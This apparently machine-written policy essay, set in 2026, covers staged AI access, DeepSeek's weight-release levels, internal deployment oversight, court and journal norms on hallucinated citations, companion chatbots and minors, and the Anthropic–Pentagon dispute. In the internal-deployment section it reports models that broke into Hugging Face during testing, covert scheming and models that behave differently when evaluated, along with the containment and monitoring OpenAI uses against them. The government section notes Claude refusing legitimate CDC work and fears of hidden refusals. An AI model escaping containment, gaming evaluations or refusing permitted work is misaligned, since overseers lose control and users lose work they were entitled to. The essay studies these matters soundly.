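$$B = t_{wide} - t_{forecast}$$

where $t_{forecast}$ is when people can clearly see a capability coming and $t_{wide}$ is when it becomes widely available. Staged access makes $t_{wide}$ later. Better testing makes $t_{forecast}$ earlier, and Toner favours both.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. At that rate, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due around August, though the lag for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may differ. Toner had described a longer delay, often a couple of years, before a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip. The two figures measure different things, since an open-weight model that is four months behind may still need expensive hardware.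 A well-funded group could therefore use it long before a lone hacker could.

Whether four months is enough depends on what has to be prepared. It may be enough to patch a web browser that updates itself. It is very little time for operators of critical infrastructure to learn about the new threats and rework their security practices, as Toner proposes, and it is nowhere near enough to develop a universal flu vaccine. People have to begin the slower tasks when a capability is forecast, rather than wait for a model's release. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for biology had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Health agencies that started stockpiling protective equipment then would have had more than a year by the time Astra came out.

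Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, and they argue that controlling diffusion blocks good uses along with bad ones and gets harder as the number of developers grows. Their definition suggests that developers should judge a stage of access by how much the first group's actions reduced the harm the next group could do, rather than by how long the stage lasted or how few people had access.

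Toner acknowledges limits to her argument. She thinks society would probably cope badly if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly made already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and doesn't apply to a system that escapes human control, because such a system would put its first users at risk.

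### When the next step is a download

Companies that publish weights help determine how long the buffer lasts. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, which built its reputation on models anyone could download, set conditions for future releases in a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

Under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer a model through its website or API doesn't extend to releasing the weights for download, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. Downloaded weights don't include the filters on the company's servers, so DeepSeek tests every candidate for download with those filters off. It assigns each model a level in each risk area, because a model can trail the leaders overall and still have a worrying skill.

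| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but short of the global frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, strict mitigation and committee approval; it also considers a staged release |
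| L3 | At or beyond the global frontier | Committee approval, and proof of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

The ethics committee that approves weights at L2 and above has at least seven members, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts join when needed. 刘 adds that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

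The comparison with existing models makes sense, because withholding a model prevents little harm if a stronger one is already free to download. But it makes the standard depend on what other companies release. If another company publishes a very capable model without much testing, that model becomes the new benchmark, and a DeepSeek model just below it falls from L2 to L1 although its abilities haven't changed. The least cautious developer can therefore loosen the conditions for all the others. An absolute standard, such as whether the model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, would not change with other companies' releases.

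*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, also supports release in tiers. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public, so staging can help only before then. A developer might offer the model through its own service for some months, watch what people do with it, and then decide about the weights. DeepSeek's split between service and weights makes this possible, but doesn't set the length of the first stage.

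### Who gets in first, and who doesn't

Staged access gives power to whoever chooses the first users. Several of Anthropic's launch partners are among the richest companies in the world, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access to Mythos was a commercial advantage as well as a public service. Organizations without early access, such as a hospital with two IT staff, had to wait for others to release patches.

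Anthropic could reply that the hospital runs on software from those partners and benefits from their repairs without needing the model. The credits and the money for open-source projects also helped groups that could not have paid. This is a good defence of a short head start, but it weakens over time because the partners keep learning how to work with the model while others can't. A developer could limit the advantage by publishing its criteria for choosing partners and naming a date by which it will either widen access or explain why not.

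If a government enforced the restrictions indefinitely, the concentration of power would be worse. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that AI poses risks of misuse but warns that extraordinary interventions have severe drawbacks. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and it was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck once a model's weights are public. Most of these drawbacks come from trying to maintain restrictions permanently, which is why Toner's distinction between a delay and a ban matters.

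Chosen partners are also unlike the public. They are skilled and vetted, and they know that the developer is watching. They would probably not have produced GPT-3's medical spam, and professional security staff are unlikely to ask a model to approve of an eating disorder. Small groups miss rare problems even when their members are typical. If one user in 10,000 runs into a certain harm, the chance that a group of 1,000 includes at least one such case is

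$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

A harm that is almost certain to appear among 100,000 users may not appear in a first stage with a few thousand experts. If no harm appears in that stage, that is therefore little evidence of how the model will affect lonely people or schoolchildren.

This objection is not decisive against Project Glasswing, because the programme's main purpose was repair. It would be if Anthropic had used the programme to find out how the public would treat Mythos. OpenAI's approach with Astra provides some of the missing evidence about public use, because ordinary customers use everything except the riskiest functions. But it can't show how the public would use those functions. For that, a developer has to rely on tests and on what specialists do, and it would be unwise to treat a good record with specialists as evidence that general release is safe.

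### Use inside the company

A developer's own staff get a model before any outside partner does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own AI research gets further ahead of its competitors, which gives it a reason not to sell them that model.

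Stix and her co-authors at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, focus on two dangers. A model that covertly pursues its own goals might gain access and resources while helping to build its successors. A company might also gain enough power from its internal AI to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Both dangers are hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally, which is part of their complaint.

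They make five main recommendations:

- Companies should test for covert scheming before internal use, and extend their safety frameworks to cover that use.
- An internal usage policy should say which staff may use a system and under what conditions, with levels of access that reflect need.
- An oversight board and a dedicated team should supervise internal deployment.
- Selected staff and government agencies should receive information on the system's capabilities and safeguards before internal deployment begins.
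- Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies.

They also examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Regulators may therefore already have some authority over internal use, if courts read the laws that way.

By late 2026 OpenAI had adopted rules that resemble part of this list. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage.

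OpenAI changes its protections as a model moves from training to internal use. During training it is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in virtual machines (simulated computers that keep the model away from the real one), and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Containment has to loosen once employees start using the model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, staff can let the model reach more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. It monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and a system called Control Room can stop further output from research workloads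 within 35 seconds of an order.

These rules address much of the objection that none of the steps cover internal use, at least at one company, but they came after a failure. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested, so the harm began before the first review between stages could have caught it. OpenAI appears to have recognized this problem. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company says it cannot yet produce full safety cases for training, and describes them as an aspiration.

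A review also depends on the quality of its evidence. OpenAI combines fixed tests for known failures, observations from real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated. Surprisingly, they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help to show that a new model is safer than an old one, but they are worse at measuring how safe it is in absolute terms, which a reviewer needs to know to decide whether it is safe enough for the next stage.

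OpenAI makes the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

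Apollo's terms show how much outsiders can learn this way. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and examine, among other claims, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even with that access, an assessor who can only publish has less power than one who can stop a model from moving to the next stage.

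## How do professions and the public form norms once a system is in use?

Professions and the public have to work out some norms for using an AI system themselves, usually while it is already in daily use. The developer's usage policy doesn't settle what a judge will accept in a brief, what an editor will print, or what parents will let a child do with a chatbot.

A new norm can spread by three routes:

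- A formal authority, such as a legislature or a court, imposes it and punishes people who break it.
- An informal authority, such as a journal, a university or a professional body, promotes it among people who could go elsewhere.
- It arises from below, as people adjust to what those around them do.

Formal authorities can enforce a rule but may be slow to drop a bad one. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 held self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads, and Parliament took 31 years to repeal it. Informal authorities can act within days, but they watch one another, so the answer of the first or most prestigious institution may spread even if it isn't the best. Norms that arise from below are the hardest to predict. In computer models and laboratory experiments, rival conventions compete for a long time before one quickly takes over, and the winner may not be the most useful.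 In one experiment, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn an established convention.

### Invented cases in court filings

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database Charlotin maintains at the business school HEC Paris, records that the lawyers at first stood by the cases. They gave the court copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

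When a lawyer cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT, Judge P. Kevin Castel called it an "unprecedented circumstance", according to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023). On 4 May 2023 he ordered one of the lawyers involved to show why he should not be punished. On 22 June he fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, as ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports.

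In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel applied an existing rule to lawyers' use of AI. He relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than ChatGPT. His order said that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. Under this norm, lawyers may use AI but must check what it gives them.

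Other authorities then wrote rules specifically for AI. On 30 May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' existing duties to AI, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all its cases but decided against it. In late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require each filing to include verification that the legal authorities it cites exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* notes.

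Publicity alone did little to stop lawyers from repeating the Avianca mistake. The software developer Willison (2025) recalls expecting the story to prevent this, but Charlotin had found 116 cases worldwide by May 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October.

Penalties have varied widely. Among 587 such entries, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction. When lawyers had to pay, the median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. The outcome was much harsher in a New York trademark case, where a lawyer kept filing false citations while the judge was deciding whether to punish him for earlier ones. He had put his brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the cases himself, and 14 of the 60 didn't exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination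 to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026 and ordered the lawyer to pay $38,878 in October.

These decisions have also produced a second norm, that a lawyer who finds a fake citation should say so at once. In 2026, one federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had been candid, and another wrote that it might have. An Oregon judge treated quietly deleting fake cases as a cover-up. Judges, rather than a legislature or bar committee, developed this norm case by case, and lawyers can learn it by reading what happened to other lawyers.

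The number of cases may now be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, which is on pace for about 200. The drop may shrink as Charlotin finds more older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of those cases date from before the fourth quarter.

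Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, so it is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful. The decline also doesn't seem to come from lawyers giving up AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

### AI in scientific papers and reviews

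Journals acted faster than courts. By January 2023 a few papers and preprints had listed ChatGPT as an author. That month *Nature* and *Science* both announced that a language model could not be an author. *Nature*'s reason was that an author must be accountable for the work. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, barred submitted papers from including text written by a language model, unless the text was part of an experiment. Many publishers later asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Critics pointed out that this burdens scientists who write in a second language, since journals don't usually ask authors to disclose that a person corrected their English.

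Peer review needed rules of its own because reviewers see unpublished work in confidence. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred reviewers from using generative AI to assess grant applications. Conference reviewers were already using it. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated that language models had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences.

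Compliance with disclosure rules has been low where anyone has measured it. The American Association for Cancer Research, which requires disclosure, ran detection software on submissions to its journals. It found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, yet fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed using AI. Such software makes mistakes, but a few false positives can't explain so large a gap.

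Invented references give a clearer measure, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers, mainly in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that software compared each cited title with publication databases and flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined 400 of those and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 in 2023 to 23 in early 2026 per 10,000 papers.

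The rise was steeper in medicine and the life sciences. A separate Columbia study, summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*, found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Neither rate is high, and the first study couldn't prove that AI was responsible for every fake. Just 27 papers, each with five or more suspect references, accounted for over a third of all suspect references.

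Journals and universities usually punish these breaches after publication, if at all. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that researchers at Korean institutions have had 205 papers retracted since 2023 over AI-generated material. One researcher, whose government-funded study had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references, was banned from publishing in journals for three years.

Fabricated references might become rare as models improve, before the journals solve the problem. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer-reviewed, of 50 behaviours that researchers had documented in language models since late 2022. Nearly half had mostly disappeared from newer models, on average about 16 months after publication. But many people still use older models, and Topaz warned that fabricated references had kept rising.

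### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character and keeps up the relationship over time. The American company Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022. Teenagers adopted such products quickly. According to a Common Sense Media survey cited in El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026), 72% of teens had tried a companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Teenagers were forming their own norm of using companions, since many could see that their friends used them and few adults had told them not to.

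Italy's privacy regulator objected early, ordering another companion app, Replika, in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages. American authorities took much longer to act. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

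The companies then changed their products. Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024 and stopped offering them open-ended chats in November 2025. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

New York enacted the first state law on AI companions in May 2025, and it took effect that November. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) explains that operators must tell users they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours, and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California passed its own companion law in October 2025.

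Both states have since passed stricter laws. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law, which requires operators to either determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). California now also requires developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). New York's second law, signed on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 kinds of feature for minors, including chatbots that claim to have emotions, flatter the user or encourage secrecy.

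The second New York law also covers far more products. The first applied to systems designed to simulate a human relationship, while the second covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, with exceptions for tools limited to tasks such as customer service or research. Legislators had evidently learned that people can come to use a general assistant as a companion even if nobody designed it to be one.

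Some of the new wording may cause trouble. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. The law doesn't define flattery, for example. It also bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about their health in an earlier session. That protects privacy, but as written it could stop a chatbot from detecting that a child has sounded worse every night for a week.

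Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, thinks states are repeating mistakes they made with social media. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and she warns of a patchwork that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. She opposes blanket bans and age verification, and favours parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues instead for legal duties, because the group doesn't trust voluntary commitments. The record up to 2025 supports that distrust in one respect, since Character.AI made its largest changes only after families had sued. The record doesn't show that New York's list of banned features is the right one.

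### How long the rules took

The table counts only rules that someone other than the developer wrote specifically for AI. For courts and companions it covers the United States.

| Case | First release | Harm first visible | First rule | Enforceable from | Release to rule | Rule to enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations in court | November 2022 | May 2023 | May 2023, one judge's order | May 2023 | 6 months | None |
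| AI in scientific papers | November 2022 | January 2023 | January 2023, journal and conference policies | January 2023, in principle | Under 2 months | None, in principle |
| Companion chatbots and minors | September 2022 | October 2024 | May 2025, New York | November 2025 | 32 months | 6 months |

The first rule in each row is the narrowest. Florida's rule for its whole court system came 42 months after ChatGPT's release, and New York's stricter law on AI companions will take effect more than 51 months after Character.AI opened.

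Science had a rule first, yet breaches multiplied for three years, so writing a rule quickly does not guarantee that people will follow it. If a typical flaw lasts about 16 months after researchers describe it, a rule aimed at one flaw may also arrive after the flaw has gone. The courts' rule avoids this problem because it requires lawyers to check their citations, whatever tool produced them. New York's ban on flattery may stay relevant because, in the analysis that UA.News describes, approval of users' preferences was one of only three behaviours that had become stronger in newer models.

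### Why some norms hold better than others

Courts had the most favourable conditions. Every brief carries the name of the person responsible for it, so a judge can trace a fake citation to someone. The judge can also refuse the brief and punish its author. The opposing side has a motive to look for fakes and can find them easily with free tools from the Free Law Project, where Hicks works, which check citations against real court records.

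Even there, the conditions don't hold for everyone. About 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by tools they used because they couldn't afford a lawyer. Misdescriptions of real cases are also harder to catch than invented citations, because somebody has to read the case to find them. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations and 26% were misdescriptions.

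Judges sometimes break the norms on AI use that they are expected to enforce. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit removed a federal judge from a Mississippi case in October 2026. His court had issued an order, drafted by a law clerk using AI, that cited a nonexistent decision and declarations from fictitious people. The appeals court could correct this only because someone noticed and appealed. Britain has no official count of AI hallucination cases, but the barrister Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

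Journals can reject a paper, but they often don't check for fake references. Topaz's team showed that software can check millions of references, so journals could run the same test on every submission before publication. They can't do the same for undisclosed AI writing, because no test can prove who wrote a sentence. Harm is also harder to trace in science than in court. A fake case can mislead a judge about a particular dispute, while a fake reference mostly wastes the time of unknown readers, who may never complain.

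For companion chatbots, all three conditions were missing at first. The conversations were private, so parents and regulators couldn't see a breach. The only gatekeeper was the company, which wanted more users. Suicide has many causes, and without the chat records nobody could have linked a death to a chatbot. Garcia and the Raines later found their sons' conversations, and the lawsuits made the harm visible. New York's new law is meant to supply the missing conditions. It requires age checks, provides a public website for complaints and lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation.

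Bicchieri's definition of a norm helps to explain the difference. A lawyer can read about other lawyers being punished, so she knows what judges expect, although she rarely sees whether her colleagues check their citations. A scientist has little idea how many others disclose their use of AI, and if he suspects that most don't, he has less reason to disclose his own.

### The people who never agreed to the trial

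While these norms were forming, some of the harm fell on people who had not chosen to take part in an experiment with AI. The client in the New York trademark case lost by default because of what its lawyer did. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*, citing the *Guardian*, describes a British police officer who had Microsoft's Copilot write the personal statement of a woman whose former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife.

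Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, asks why society demands a decade of trials for a new cancer drug but let Apple release the iPhone with none (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016). In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is therefore an experiment on society, even if no one recognizes it as one.

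Van de Poel thinks informed consent, which medical researchers ask of each subject, fits technology badly. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect, and requiring each person's consent would let any one of them veto it, however large the benefits to others. The information people would need may also not exist, because some of the risks are unknown. He therefore derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics.

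| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | No other reasonable way to learn; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility without lock-in; no damage to society's resilience |
| Do good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
| Respect autonomy | Subjects are informed; democratically legitimate bodies approve; subjects can influence the experiment; subjects can withdraw |
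| Be just | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly; hazards and benefits are fairly shared; harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

He treats each condition as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he allows that experience may show that some need revising.

Character.AI's service for American teenagers did poorly by these criteria between its launch in 2022 and Garcia's lawsuit in 2024. The company could reasonably expect some benefit, since lonely people may enjoy talking to a chatbot. It could also monitor conversations and switch the service off. But it could have learned a good deal by offering the service only to adults first. Instead, it let in anyone who claimed to be at least 13, so it neither contained the risk nor scaled up carefully. Teenagers were the users who most needed extra protection, but they got no separate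 model until December 2024.

The result for autonomy is mixed. The service displayed a notice that the characters' statements were made up, and users could leave at any time. But a teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot may find it hard to leave, and the notice didn't warn of attachment. Parents had almost no influence, and some didn't know their children were using the service. No elected body had approved it.

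Requiring that approval before release might also have kept companions from everyone, including adults who benefited from them, for the 32 months that New York needed to pass even a disclosure rule. A release limited to adults would have met more of the conditions with much less delay, but it would have required the kind of age checks that Ambrose opposes.

New York's second law meets several of the conditions that the launch did not. An elected legislature approved its terms, minors get special protection, and families can at least complain to the state. Compensation remains weak. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a family that wants damages still has to bring an ordinary lawsuit, as Garcia did.

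## Who decides when the user is a government?

A government agency that uses AI is a customer and accepts a usage policy when it signs a contract. But it belongs to a state that makes and enforces the law, so it can punish a supplier in ways that no other customer can. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) went to court after disagreeing about two limits on how the department could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. The department wanted permission to use Claude for anything the law allows.

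### Two limits that existed only on paper

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Most of the facts in it were undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

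The policy had always contained the two bans, which for a long time caused no trouble. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It can't see what the department asks Claude to do, and it can't alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to profile a million Americans, the company could have learned of it only from someone else.

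In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put similar language in all its contracts for buying AI.

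According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, the two sides were arguing more about who has the authority to rule out a use than about any planned use.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Judge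 Lin later pointed out that, by making both threats, Hegseth implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

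Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting off Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But negotiations continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

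### The government's argument

The government mainly appeals to democratic authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change what the military may lawfully do, but nobody elected Amodei, and a soldier who disagrees with Anthropic's usage policy cannot vote against it.

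The government also argues that commanders need tools they can rely on. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. That would be a serious defect in any rule meant for combat, because commanders can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack. Government lawyers also cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but the episode shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work.

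Finally, the department can't fully inspect a model. Anthropic trains Claude before delivery, even if it can't reach the model afterwards, and the government's lawyers said the company could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into Claude. Staff might then discover a hidden refusal in the middle of an operation. An early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some concerning questions about vendor reliability.

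The argument from democratic authority would be very strong against a company that wanted to approve or reject individual operations. Amodei denied wanting this, saying that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The argument is weaker against a general limit that the company states in advance, because a department that dislikes the limit can buy from someone else.

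### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic defends its two limits on different grounds. On surveillance, it argues that AI changes what the government can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In his statement of 26 February, Amodei gave the example of records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which agencies can already buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and people could never read and connect them all, but a model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The law has stayed the same while that work has become far easier, which is an example of the pacing problem.

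On weapons, Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the department that the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic didn't suit its needs.

The weapons argument draws on the developer's expertise, since a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. But the department knows more about combat, and it tests each Claude model itself before approving it. A limit based on reliability should also end once models are reliable enough. If joint tests showed that a later model made fewer fatal mistakes than trained soldiers in the same conditions, Anthropic would need a new reason to keep the ban.

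Expertise gives much weaker support to the surveillance argument. Anthropic knows how to train a model, which gives it some insight into what surveillance could become, but it has no better claim than any other citizen to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept. The company's better defence is that it may decline to sell a service it thinks harmful, just as the department may decline to buy from it.

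"All lawful uses" is also a looser standard than it sounds when the user helps decide what is lawful. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, is a directive that the Defense Department wrote and can rewrite. Surveillance programmes often operate in secret, so courts may never hear from the people affected.

### Why two courts disagreed

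Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in California on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court, which weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

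The courts' final rulings went opposite ways:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law in question | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
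| Effect of skipping required procedures | Enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

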